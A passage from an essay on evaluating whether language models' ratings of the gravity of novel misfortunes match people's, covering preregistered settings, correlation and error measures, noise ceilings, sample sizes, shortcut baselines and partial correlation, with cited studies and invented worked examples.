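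The main run should therefore include no examples, unless the human raters saw some. A tester who wants to try examples can add a separate run and leave them out of the score. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) set aside 20% of its 97 rated stories as examples and used the rest to check the model's ratings.

### Choosing the settings in advance

All these choices give a tester room to find the result they hoped for. Cummins's results from a published survey comparison varied widely with the settings. Cummins also tried 252 combinations on a smaller problem, using data from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Nine models answered the same questions on behalf of each person.

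People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulated answers, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the answers are). The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

The human figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the models' figures differed from people's. The wide range therefore doesn't prove that the models were bad at the task, but it does show that a tester who tried many settings and reported only one could have claimed almost any level of agreement.

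Choosing the best settings on part of the data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Using half of the people, Cummins chose the settings that brought the model's correlation closest to the human one (0.169 versus 0.165). On the other half, the same settings gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. The method worked better in the survey comparison, which had 500 people.

Average ratings of situations are probably steadier than simulated answers from individuals, so a gravity test may vary less. But three wordings, three temperatures and reasoning on or off already give 18 possible results. If the tester chooses the version that agrees best with people on the familiar controls, that choice will inflate the score for the controls but may not inflate the score for the novel situations, which alone could create a gap between the two.

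A tester can avoid this by trying the settings on practice situations of both kinds, then publishing the chosen settings, the measures and the rules for missing answers before the real run. The report should also include the results from the other 17 versions, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### What each measure misses

Here are five situations from earlier examples, with invented ratings from people and three models. One model keeps its ratings close to the middle of the scale, one adds 15 points to every rating, and one only separates bad situations from harmless ones.

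| | People | Squeezed | Shifted | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letters | 80 | 62 | 95 | 72 |
| The affair | 75 | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| The lost whistle | 60 | 54 | 75 | 72 |
| The birthday cards | 10 | 34 | 25 | 8 |
| The surprise party | 5 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 18.0 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
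| **Slope** | | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of ratings. It ignores any constant shift or stretch, so the squeezed and shifted models get a perfect score. Rank correlation compares only the order of the situations. It would not penalize a model that put the letters one point above the party, as long as the order was right.

The average absolute error is how many points the model's ratings are off by on average, ignoring direction. Both the shift and the squeeze increase this error, but it can't be used to distinguish them, and the two-level model scores best on it. The slope is how much a model's rating rises for each point that people's rating rises. It can be used to identify the squeezed model, whose rating rises by only four points when gravity rises by ten.

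The two-level model doesn't distinguish the letters from the whistle, and none of these numbers fully shows this. Repeating the calculation on only the three grave situations does, because the model gives all three the same rating, which leaves the correlation undefined.

The choice of measure affects real comparisons too. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 144 moral scenarios from −4 to 4. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's (0.97), but the much smaller Qwen-3-32B had the lowest average squared error (0.57, against 1.00 for GPT-5).

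Half of the scenarios were new versions that changed the meaning of an old one, so the study closely resembles a comparison between familiar and novel situations. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. However, the average absolute error was only 0.08 of a point larger on the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A narrower range of human ratings on the new scenarios would lower the correlations in this way without much change in the error. The result is encouraging for judgments of gravity but not conclusive, because the scenarios concern ethics and nobody searched the models' training text for equivalents.

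### High correlations that hide errors

In 2025, Grizzard and colleagues compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed meaningfully from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

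The models also gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently. One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Averaging may explain part of this difference, because an average over many people can fall on almost any decimal, while a single answer tends to be a round number. Averaging 20 answers from the model makes the comparison fairer.

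GPT-5 may have less of this problem. Dillion and colleagues found that its ratings were not significantly higher or lower than people's overall. But this doesn't rule out exaggeration, because if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, the errors cancel out. Exaggeration would show up as a slope above 1.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when they don't show the difference that the experiment is about. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Llama-3.1-8B's average ratings of the doctor's character in the four versions correlated with people's at 0.92, but it rated the doctor who kept quiet (4.09 out of 6) almost the same as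 the one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

The tester should therefore report the gap between the letters and the birthday cards as well as the correlation across all the situations.

### Matching the spread of human answers

The earth mover's distance shows whether a model matches the spread of people's answers as well as their average. It is the average number of points the model's answers would have to move to match people's. If half of the raters give the letters 95, the other half give them 55 and the model always answers 75, the distance is 20.

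Asking a model the same question hundreds of times doesn't work well as a way to get a realistic spread of ratings. Wu and Dreher point out that the answers are repeated samples from a single system, not additional respondents. Dillion and colleagues asked for each rating 500 times and found that the resulting spread was among the poorest matches to the spread of people's ratings.

Asking the models directly to estimate the distribution of human answers usually worked better. They estimated either the share of people who would pick each rating or the average and standard deviation. The best method differed between models. GPT-5 did well at estimating the shares, but Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

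This is a question about other people, so it belongs in a separate conversation from the model's own rating.

Asking a model how sure it is of its rating is less useful. GPT-5's confidence had almost no relation to the size of its errors in the average ratings (a correlation of −0.02), though it tended to be less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed. Testers therefore have little reason to expect that excluding the ratings a model was unsure of would improve agreement.

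### The noise ceiling

Even a model that knew exactly what the whole population thinks would not agree perfectly with a sample of raters, since their average depends partly on who happened to take part. The noise ceiling follows from the reliability of the ratings:

noise ceiling = √reliability

The square root comes from the fact that reliability is the expected correlation between two groups' averages, both of which contain noise. The perfect model has no noise of its own, so only one group's noise lowers its score. To estimate how well a model would agree with people if the number of raters were unlimited, the tester divides by the ceiling:

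corrected correlation = raw correlation / √reliability

In this invented example, people agree less about the novel situations, as they probably would in practice:

| | Familiar controls | Novel situations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation with the model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the human averages | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The raw correlations differ by 0.10 and the corrected ones by only 0.03, so about 70% of the apparent drop is rater noise.

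Sometimes most of the disagreement between a model and people remains after the correction. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a program estimated how safe streets looked in photographs, most of which had few ratings. Its raw correlation with people was 0.262 and the ceiling was 0.737, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.355.

Noise affects the other measures as well. Even a perfect model has some average error, because the human averages are slightly off. In Dillion and colleagues' data, the averages from two halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 of a point. Noise in the human averages also multiplies the slope by the reliability, so a model with a true slope of 1 would have a measured slope of 0.96 on the familiar controls above and 0.81 on the novel situations. Dividing the measured slope by the reliability removes this difference.

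Noise in a model's ratings lowers the highest correlation it can reach with human ratings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives this limit as √(human reliability × model reliability). If human reliability is 0.81, the limit is 0.90 for a perfectly reliable model and 0.85 for a model with a reliability of 0.90. Averaging more answers from the model raises the limit.

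Researchers also use the word "ceiling" for other quantities, which makes published percentages hard to compare. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses the correlation between two groups of raters, which is the reliability itself. The model's 0.80 on the novel situations is 99% of that ceiling (0.81), but 89% of the square-root ceiling (0.90). *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) similarly uses the agreement between two halves of its raters. Its best model reached at least 98% of that limit when predicting how pleasant or sad a picture would seem to people, but only 56% to 68% when predicting how strongly it would arouse them.

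Agreement between one person and the group is a much lower standard. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) puts the ceiling for ratings of spoken fluency at 0.99, while a single trained rater correlated with the average of 80 raters at about 0.62. A model can exceed 0.62 just by being more consistent than one person. Claims that a model agrees with people "better than people do" often rely on this comparison.

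The correction removes only random noise, so the formula treats any mistake that all the raters share as part of the correct answer.

### How many situations the test needs

More raters make each human average steadier, but they can't make up for a small number of situations. Another set of 30 might happen to include more that the model finds easy. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty starts by converting the correlation *r* to a scale on which the margin of error is roughly the same for every value:

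z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The margin for a 95% interval around *z* is 1.96 / √(n − 3), where *n* is the number of situations. For the novel situations, *r* is 0.80 and *z* is 1.10. With 30 situations the margin is 0.38, so the interval for *z* is 0.72 to 1.48, which converts back to a correlation of 0.62 to 0.90.

| Situations of each kind | Familiar controls, *r* = 0.90 | Novel situations, *r* = 0.80 |
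|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 30 situations of each kind, chance could easily produce the whole difference between 0.90 and 0.80. The corrected correlation for the novel situations could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 1.00, and that range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the reliability. Corrected values can exceed 1 because the estimates are imprecise.

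Asking the model more often doesn't narrow these intervals. *The Grounding Gap* calculates its margins by resampling ten runs of each model, so they reflect how much the answers vary between runs but not the uncertainty from which words were chosen for rating. A gravity test should resample the situations as well.

A dispute about the moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reworded shows that 30 items can't settle much. Dillion and colleagues retested the scenarios with newer models, including GPT-5, and found that the average error was 1.08 points larger on the rewordings than on the originals. But they objected that people found many of the rewordings confusing. After they adjusted for people's confusion and disagreement, the gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

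The 95% interval for the adjusted gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as before the adjustment. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may also remove too much. If a scenario is hard for both people and models, controlling for people's confusion hides some of the models' real difficulty.

A tester would need about 115 situations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.80. Detecting the corrected drop from 0.92 to 0.89 with the same probability would take well over a thousand of each, more than anyone is likely to write and check. With 100 or 200 of each, the tester can detect a large drop or rule one out, and should report the interval for the difference so that readers can see how large a drop is still consistent with the data.

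## Telling extrapolation from retrieval

Suppose a model's ratings of 100 novel situations correlate with people's at 0.80, and the tester has searched for semantic duplicates and found none. The answers probably weren't in the model's training data. The model could still have reached 0.80 by giving each situation the rating of the most similar familiar event, by combining the ratings of the situation's parts, or by responding to words such as "disappeared" and "operation".

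A tester can check this by using the same shortcuts to predict the human ratings, then measuring how much the model adds to each baseline prediction.

### Predicting the ratings by shortcut

A nearest-event baseline gives each novel situation the rating of the closest familiar event, so it requires a list of perhaps 200 familiar events that people have already rated. The event closest in wording is often not the closest in meaning, so two baselines are worth making, one that uses embeddings to pick the closest event and one that asks people to pick it.

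Relying on a single event is crude, since a model could draw on several. A better baseline averages the ratings of several familiar events and gives the more similar ones more weight:

prediction = sum of (similarity × rating) / sum of similarities

Here is an invented calculation for the letters:

| Familiar event | Similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A family fakes letters from a dead son | 0.8 | 85 |
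| A friend invents a woman's online boyfriend | 0.7 | 60 |
| A wife conceals an affair | 0.5 | 75 |

The prediction is (68 + 42 + 37.5) / 2.0, or about 74. If people rate the letters 80, a model's rating of 78 is barely better than that prediction.

For compound situations, the sum-of-parts baseline covers the shortcut of combining known ratings.

A word-sentiment baseline averages the pleasantness ratings of the words in each situation, using lists in which people have rated thousands of single words. It should fail on "A toddler calls her nanny 'Mummy' and waves goodbye to her mother with a smile", where nearly every word is pleasant, and on "A laboratory admits that a man's fatal tumour was a clerical error". A test set without such items can't distinguish a model that understands the situations from one that reacts to sad words.

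The tester can also damage the text to measure how much the model relies on individual words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes all the nouns from tests in which a model has to decide how two passages are logically related. Olmo 3 32B retained 70% of its performance on one such test, MNLI, but only 23% on part of a harder one, ANLI. Because the effect varies so much between tests, the tester has to measure it separately for gravity. For example, the tester can put the words of each situation in alphabetical order and ask the model for a rating. If those ratings match people's ratings of the intact text almost as well as the model's normal ratings do, the words alone may be enough for the model to rate gravity that well.

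Beating a baseline is a first step toward showing that a model extrapolates. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models trained on examples explained 53% to 59% of the variation in how memorable people find single words, while a baseline that used a word's frequency, number of meanings and number of synonyms explained 28%. But those figures don't show how much of the variation the models explained was also explained by the baseline.

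### Removing what the baseline explains

Partial correlation measures the agreement that remains between a model and people once the baseline has explained what it can of both:

partial correlation = (*r*ₕₘ − *r*ₕᵦ × *r*ₘᵦ) / √((1 − *r*ₕᵦ²) × (1 − *r*ₘᵦ²))

Here *r*ₕₘ is the correlation between people and the model, *r*ₕᵦ between people and the baseline, and *r*ₘᵦ between the model and the baseline.

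Suppose the nearest-event baseline correlates at 0.70 with people's judgments and 0.85 with the model's. If the model correlates at 0.80 with people, the partial correlation controlling for the baseline is (0.80 − 0.595) / 0.376, or about 0.54. If the model correlates at 0.65 with people, the numerator falls to 0.055 and the partial correlation to about 0.15.

| | Model at 0.80 | Model at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
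| Partial correlation | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 95% interval with 100 situations | 0.39 to 0.67 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Variation in human ratings explained by the baseline | 49% | 49% |
| Variation explained by the baseline and the model together | 64% | 50% |

If the baseline correlates with gravity at 0.70, a model that follows the baseline at 0.85, with errors unrelated to gravity, would reach a correlation of 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60. If a model scores 0.65 on 100 situations, the difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.

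The tester should do the same calculation with people. If two halves of the human sample correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.70 with the baseline, the partial correlation between the halves, controlling for the baseline, is 0.80. The stronger model, at 0.54, therefore captures some of what people see beyond the nearest event, but far from all of it.

A noisy baseline makes a model look better than it is. If the baseline rests on few raters, or the tester picked the wrong familiar events, part of the shortcut's influence stays in the result. If the baseline in the example has a reliability of 0.80, correcting for its noise lowers the partial correlation from 0.54 to 0.29. The familiar events therefore need as many raters as the novel situations.

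It is also best to control for all the baselines at once, by fitting a regression that predicts people's ratings from every baseline and then adding the model's ratings. This still controls only for the shortcuts the tester thought of.

### Comparisons that are harder to pass by shortcut

Researchers have also used psychology experiments to compare how well models match people on familiar and novel items. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 small models on the human choices used to train Centaur, then tested the models on new participants in the same experiments and on 18 experiments outside the training data.

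For eight comparable models, Oh and Gobet's scores imply that the typical probability a model gave to a person's actual choice was between 58% and 60% in the familiar experiments and between 36% and 45% in the new ones. The new experiments may have been harder to predict, so the drop alone proves little. A comparison with the best model that had not trained on the choices is more informative. All 14 trained models beat it on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. A high score on the familiar controls may likewise be a poor guide to which model will do best on the letters.

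Oh and Gobet also tested whether such models could rely on continuing the pattern of a person's past choices, as earlier work had suggested they mostly do. They kept the layout of each prompt and the past choices, but cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced the details of what people saw with vague phrases such as "a shape". Across 27 experiments, the models did worse than chance on average, so the pattern alone was not enough to predict people's choices. A gravity test could include a version of the letters case reduced to "a man received some things from some people for some time". If a model still rated it 80, it would be responding to the format.

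Measuring agreement at several degrees of novelty is more informative than making a single comparison. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used letter puzzles such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" They set some puzzles in the normal alphabet and others in alphabets where 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, or where symbols replaced the letters. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the accuracy of three older GPT models fell. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did badly with every alphabet, so steady accuracy can also mean that the task is too difficult.

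The decline may also be due to poor counting. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letters, which models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find each letter's position, it solved such puzzles at a roughly human level. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, but that is easier than solving a whole puzzle. Models could likewise do worse on novel misfortunes if these need more steps of inference than familiar ones, which is another reason to include versions that spell out the consequences.

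How new a problem looks to a person is also a poor predictor of how well a model will do on it. In another of Lewis and Mitchell's tasks, the solver fills the gap in a grid of digits. GPT-4 scored 81% with the gap in its usual corner and 48% with the gap elsewhere, but replacing every digit with a symbol barely changed its score (79%). People scored between 70% and 77% on all three versions. A tester should therefore grade a situation's novelty by how many judges called the closest training passage a duplicate, not by how odd the situation seems.

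Evidence on Centaur is mixed. *Centaur* (2024) reports that the model still predicted people's choices when experiments had a new cover story, an extra option or an entirely new subject. But in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a simple purpose-built model did better than Centaur on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur successfully on a task close to its training data, but predicts that its performance will decline gradually as tasks get further from that data.

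Pairs in which wording and gravity come apart show the direction of a model's errors. The tester can express this as a pull towards the familiar event:

pull = (model's rating − people's rating) / (people's rating of the familiar event − people's rating)

Both ratings in the numerator are of the new situation. A pull of 0 means no error, and a pull of 1 means that the model has given the new situation the familiar event's rating. If people rate the lost whistle 60 and a toothache 20, a model that rates the whistle 28 has a pull of 0.8. The measure is useful only where the two events differ clearly in gravity.

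In one of the reworded moral scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, offering to help an elderly neighbour paint his house becomes offering to help him paint his dog. People gave the original an average rating of 3.22 and the reworded version 0.24. GPT-4o-mini gave the reworded version 2.78, a pull of 0.85. In another, taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win becomes running on the course in order to win. People mildly approved of the reworded version (1.22), but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9, about the same as cheating.

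The most direct comparison is to train a model with and without the related text, as linguists already do. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) calls this "controlled rearing" or "filtered corpus training", and says that most studies have used it to show how models generalise to usages for which they had little or no direct evidence. For gravity, a tester could train one copy of a model on text without any stories in which somebody writes in an absent person's name, and a second copy on text that keeps those stories but lacks an equal amount of unrelated material. If both copies rate the letters about as people do, the model didn't need those stories to judge them.

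Results for grammar may not apply to judgments of gravity, which depend on meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested small models on the phrase "let alone", which in "He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose" implies that roasting a goose is harder. The study removed the phrase and related expressions from the models' training text. The models could still generalise about the phrase's form but showed no sensitivity to its meaning.

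*Under the Influence* (2026), which filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, also describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented words into the training text instead of filtering it. The models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. The successes in other studies may therefore have depended on useful text that the filters missed.

Training a capable model twice to test its gravity ratings would be very expensive, and a small model may rate even divorce inaccurately. Adding text, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with murder mysteries, would be cheaper. If adding ten stories about faked letters moves a model's rating from 55 to 80, the model needed such stories to match people's ratings. If the rating was already 79, the model probably didn't need those particular stories, although its training data may have included similar ones.

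### The right rating for different reasons

A model can pass many of these comparisons and still read a situation differently from people. Wu and Dreher's study of a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing shows how. Besides judging the doctor's character, people and five models rated four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. All ratings ran from 1 to 6. This table shows how the averages changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

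| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both the models and people judged that reporting the fraud reflected well on the doctor and showed a sense of duty. But people did not think the doctor who reported it cared more about helping others, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the doctor who reported it as more motivated to help, and most rated hostility as about the same or lower.

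People who suspected hostility also tended to judge the doctor's character less favourably. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher estimated the link in people by combining an online panel of 742 with the 125 people whose ratings are in the table, who came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website.

The study covers only one story, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analyses in advance. The models also gave so many top scores that the links between their ratings are hard to estimate. They gave all three questions about duty the maximum in 45% to 71% of responses. The ratings are further answers from the models, so they don't show how a model reached its judgment of character. They do show that agreement on one question doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

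People and a model could also give the same gravity rating for different reasons. People might rate the man's discovery of the letters 80 mainly because his neighbours betrayed him, while a model gives it 80 because his brother is missing. Asking both to rate the betrayal, the uncertainty and the humiliation separately would show this difference. A stronger check would be to change the situation so that the brother turns out to be safe. People might still rate the discovery 70, while the model's rating drops to 35.

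Few evaluations go this far. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts from the models, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 required justifications, and 23 examined whether models could judge which facts of a case mattered.

### What each pattern of results would support

| Result on the novel situations | Most likely explanation | What to check |
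|---|---|---|
| Agreement stays high, well above the baselines, and the model keeps the gaps within pairs | Extrapolation | Whether the search missed duplicates |
| Agreement is high, but little remains after removing the baselines | A shortcut, or situations that need nothing more | Whether two groups of people agree beyond the baselines |
| Agreement falls, and errors pull towards familiar events | Retrieval of the wrong answer | Whether the model misread a word |
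| Agreement falls, and people's own ratings split or shift | Unclear situations | Comprehension questions |
| The model departs from people but gives steady, well-supported answers | A wish to answer correctly rather than typically | A question about what most people would say |
| Agreement is low on the familiar controls too | Trouble with the scale or the instructions | Practice items |

If people can't say who wrote the letters, the situation is unclear and their average rating isn't a fair target. The tester should drop such items before seeing the models' ratings, because dropping them afterwards makes it easy to discard whatever the models got wrong. But a wide spread of ratings doesn't by itself make an item unclear. Ratings of the innocent marathon runner had a standard deviation of 2.68, one of the largest in the set, yet the sentence is simple and GPT-4o-mini's answer was plainly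 a mistake.

A "wish" to answer correctly is shorthand for what training rewards. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, which may differ from the answers people would give themselves. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that this stage of training, which follows pretraining, reduced models' agreement with human behaviour. With an open model, the tester can compare the versions from before and after this stage. If the earlier version rates the letters as people do and the chatbot rates them lower, that is weak evidence that the chatbot can't judge the situation.

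Asking for a prediction of the average human rating is a cheaper check. Suppose a model gives the letters 50 in its own rating but predicts that most people would say 78. It can anticipate the popular answer, and its own answer reflects something else, perhaps an expectation that the man will recover. If it gives 50 both times, that explanation loses most of its force. (GPT-5's trouble predicting imperfect judgments of board games is a reason for caution, because a model may know a better answer and still fail to predict the usual one.)

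### Objections to the distinction

Someone might object that people also judge new misfortunes by analogy. A rater who has never received a forged letter will think of an affair or a family secret, so it seems unfair to call it retrieval when a model does the same.

The objection is right about people, but models can use analogies differently from people. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how English adjectives become nouns, as "available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness". They invented 200 adjectives, such as "pepulative", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns appeared in the training text of GPT-J, an older open model. They then compared the model's choices with those of two simple programs fitted to the same text, one using rules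 and the other using similarity to stored words.

The programs did equally well on endings that nearly always follow a pattern. On adjectives ending in "-ous", which vary, the similarity program matched GPT-J's choices 70% of the time, while versions of the rule program matched them 61% to 66% of the time. The similarity program reached 70% only when it counted every occurrence of a word. For example, most words ending like "pepulative" take "-ity", but "manipulativeness" is so common in the text that GPT-J chose "pepulativeness". To match the choices of 22 English speakers, the similarity program had to count each different word once. GPT-4 resembled people even less than GPT-J did on the variable endings.

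If models judge misfortunes the way they choose word endings, one famous story could outweigh a dozen different ones that few people have told. The story of Martin Guerre's impostor appears in many books and articles, but a person who knows it would probably count it as one case. A tester could build two nearest-event baselines, one that counts each event once and one that weights each event by how often people have written about it, and see which better predicts the model's ratings. This is speculative, because choosing a word ending is very different from judging a loss.

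The test depends on whether the judge adjusts the analogy. A person may start from an affair and then notice that the man's whole street knew. The partial correlation between two groups' judgments shows whether people make such adjustments consistently enough to measure. It is also a fairer benchmark for the model than an imaginary judge who uses no analogies.

A related objection is that nothing anyone writes can be new, because its parts are already in the training text. The letters, for example, combine a missing brother, some neighbours, a deception and a span of eleven years. If judging a combination of familiar parts counts as retrieval, then so does understanding any sentence, and the test cannot distinguish extrapolation from retrieval.

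This is a good argument against a sharp border, but by definition a model extrapolates whenever stored text doesn't settle how grave the whole situation is, even if every part is familiar. Knowing how people feel about smells and about sewage works doesn't settle how bad the works are for a woman who can't smell, because her inability to smell changes how much the works matter. Models may find this step difficult. Wu and Dreher cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions between factors.

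A model that only applies a general rule it has learned, such as "a nuisance doesn't matter to a person who can't perceive it", is still extrapolating in the sense used here, because it had to recognise that the rule applied to a case nobody had described. But if adding up the situation's parts predicts people's ratings just as well, the situation doesn't require people or models to take that step, and the tester should leave it out.
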